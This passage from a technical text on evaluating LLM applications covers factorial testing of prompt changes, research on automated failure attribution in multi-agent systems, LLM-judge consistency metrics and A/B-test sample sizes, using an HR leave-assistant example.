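Developers who tried each change separately would see a drop of two points and a rise of one. Both differences are small enough to be noise, so the developers might well abandon both changes. They would reach 66% only if they happened to keep the new instruction and then tried ten passages.

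Statisticians call a test of every combination a *factorial experiment*. It adds little work here, since the developers need only one version more than the three they would test anyway (the original and each change alone). But the number of versions doubles with every additional change. Six changes give $2^6 = 64$ combinations, compared with seven versions for testing them separately. A carefully chosen 16 of the 64 can still show the effect of each change, but they leave some interactions impossible to tell apart. Interactions also take more questions to measure than simple differences. If each version gets separate questions, the developers need about twice as many per version to estimate an interaction as precisely as the difference between two versions.

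A sensible compromise is to fix obvious faults one at a time and save factorial tests for two or three settings that plausibly depend on each other, such as the number of passages and the instructions for using them. The wording of the assistant's greeting probably does not affect either.

### Automated diagnosis of agents

Reading traces takes longer when an agent acts over many steps, and longer still when several agents work together. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to find the mistake, a task they call *failure attribution*.

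In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and labeled the agent and step responsible for each failure. Of the three automatic methods they tested, the best named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time, and some did worse than random guessing. Even with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two of the best reasoning models then available, the results were too poor for practical use. These figures date from May 2025 and the models are several generations old, so the results are a baseline for later work, not an estimate of what current models can do.

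The two percentages measure different things. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines *step accuracy* as the chance of identifying the failing step and *agent accuracy* as the chance that the agent at the predicted step is the one responsible. Suppose a search agent makes the fatal mistake at step 2 and acts again at step 6. A method that selects step 6 identifies the right agent but the wrong step. Agent accuracy also depends on the number of agents, because a random guess between two agents is right half the time.

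Researchers also define the failing step differently. In *A Mechanistic Study*, it is the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), it is the earliest step after which no possible continuation could succeed. Suppose the leave agent reads last year's balance at step 2 and submits a request that nobody can withdraw at step 5. The failing step is step 2 under the first definition but step 5 under the second, because the agent could still have rechecked the balance before then. Choosing step 2 suggests correcting the source of the balance, while choosing step 5 suggests adding a check before submission. A method could give the same answers on both benchmarks and score well on one but badly on the other, so the two benchmarks' accuracy figures aren't directly comparable.

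Developers can check an attribution much as they tested the search. They correct the suspect step by hand, let the agent continue from there and see whether it succeeds. Because an agent's results vary between runs, one success proves little, and developers should compare several corrected runs with several uncorrected ones.

Other tools look for patterns across many failures. *CLEAR* (2025) introduces one that uses an LLM judge to find recurring problems in a system's outputs and presents them to developers. The TED framework by Chong and colleagues also examines whether the judge itself is consistent. The judge assesses each subgoal several times. If $z_j$ is the share of those assessments in which subgoal $j$ passes, and there are $n$ subgoals, then the agent's expected progress and its variance are

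$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j, \qquad \text{Var} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j(1-z_j).$$

Suppose the judge always passes three of the leave agent's four subgoals but passes "the agent should confirm the dates" only half the time. Expected progress is 0.875 and the variance is about 0.016, whereas the variance would be zero if the judge always gave the same verdicts. The developers should first clarify what counts as confirming, because the agent may have done nothing wrong. If the judge is consistent but expected progress is 0.9 on one attempt and 0.3 on the next, the agent is inconsistent. TED then collects specific errors and groups similar ones into broader categories.

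Chong and colleagues put the suggested remedies into an agent's design and measured its results again. The largest gains were 8–10% on their own metrics, which count an agent's best attempt out of several. Still, testing the remedies this way gives more direct evidence than most evaluation tools can offer. EvalAgent, the program by Zhou and colleagues, also ends by writing a report with causes and prioritized recommendations. Their main comparison assessed the quality of its plans and code, and didn't test whether following the recommendations would improve an agent.

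Husain has tried to automate some of the reading while keeping a person in charge. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that updates the list of failure types as someone annotates, checks earlier traces for each new type, and chooses which trace to show next. In September 2026, Husain (2026) reviewed a more automatic tool from Anthropic, which he tried on conversations from an apartment leasing assistant. It proposed an evaluation of call transfers before he had read any conversations, and it combined four different checks into one pass-or-fail result, so a developer who saw a failure would have had to work out which check had caused it. But the tool found problems that other automatic tools had missed, and Husain called it the strongest performance he had seen from that kind of approach. He had a tool of his own to compare it with, so he wasn't a neutral reviewer,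 and he expected Anthropic's tool to change soon.

### Testing changes on live users

A repair can raise the test score without helping employees, and an A/B test can check for this. The leave assistant's company should randomly assign each employee, not each question, to the old or new version, so that nobody gets different answers from the two versions on the same day.

Choosing which outcome to compare needs as much thought as choosing any other measurement. According to *AI Evals*, the developers of GitHub's coding assistant Copilot tested it both offline and live. Offline, they deleted the contents of functions from existing programs, had the model rewrite them and ran the programs' own tests. In live A/B tests, they tracked whether users accepted suggestions and whether they kept the code afterwards. Checking whether users kept the code reveals suggestions that looked right but turned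 out to be wrong. For the leave assistant, a thumbs-up is like an accepted suggestion, and a better outcome to compare would be whether the employee's booking still stands a month later.

Live tests need many users to detect small improvements. Suppose 60% of employees who consult the old version book the right leave without contacting HR, and the developers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%. They need about

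$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.65 \times 0.35)}{(0.65 - 0.60)^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

employees for each version. At 5,000 questions a year, the test would take seven months even if every question came from a different person, and the handbook might change in the meantime. A rise from 60% to 80% would need only about 80 employees per version. A company of this size can therefore confirm a major repair, such as removing the old handbook, but has to rely on offline tests for small adjustments. Copilot has enough users for both.

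Offline tests should also come first because a live test exposes people to the mistakes of an untested version. The company has no good reason to let half its employees ask a new version about parental leave before it has passed the test set. Once the version is live, the developers can keep reading samples of its traces and add any new failures to the test set as cases that later versions must pass.

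An A/B test shows whether a change helped, but not why. If the test score rises but the share of correct bookings doesn't, the developers can compare traces from the two groups. They might find that the new version gave employees the right rule, but employees still booked the wrong dates because the booking form counts public holidays as leave.
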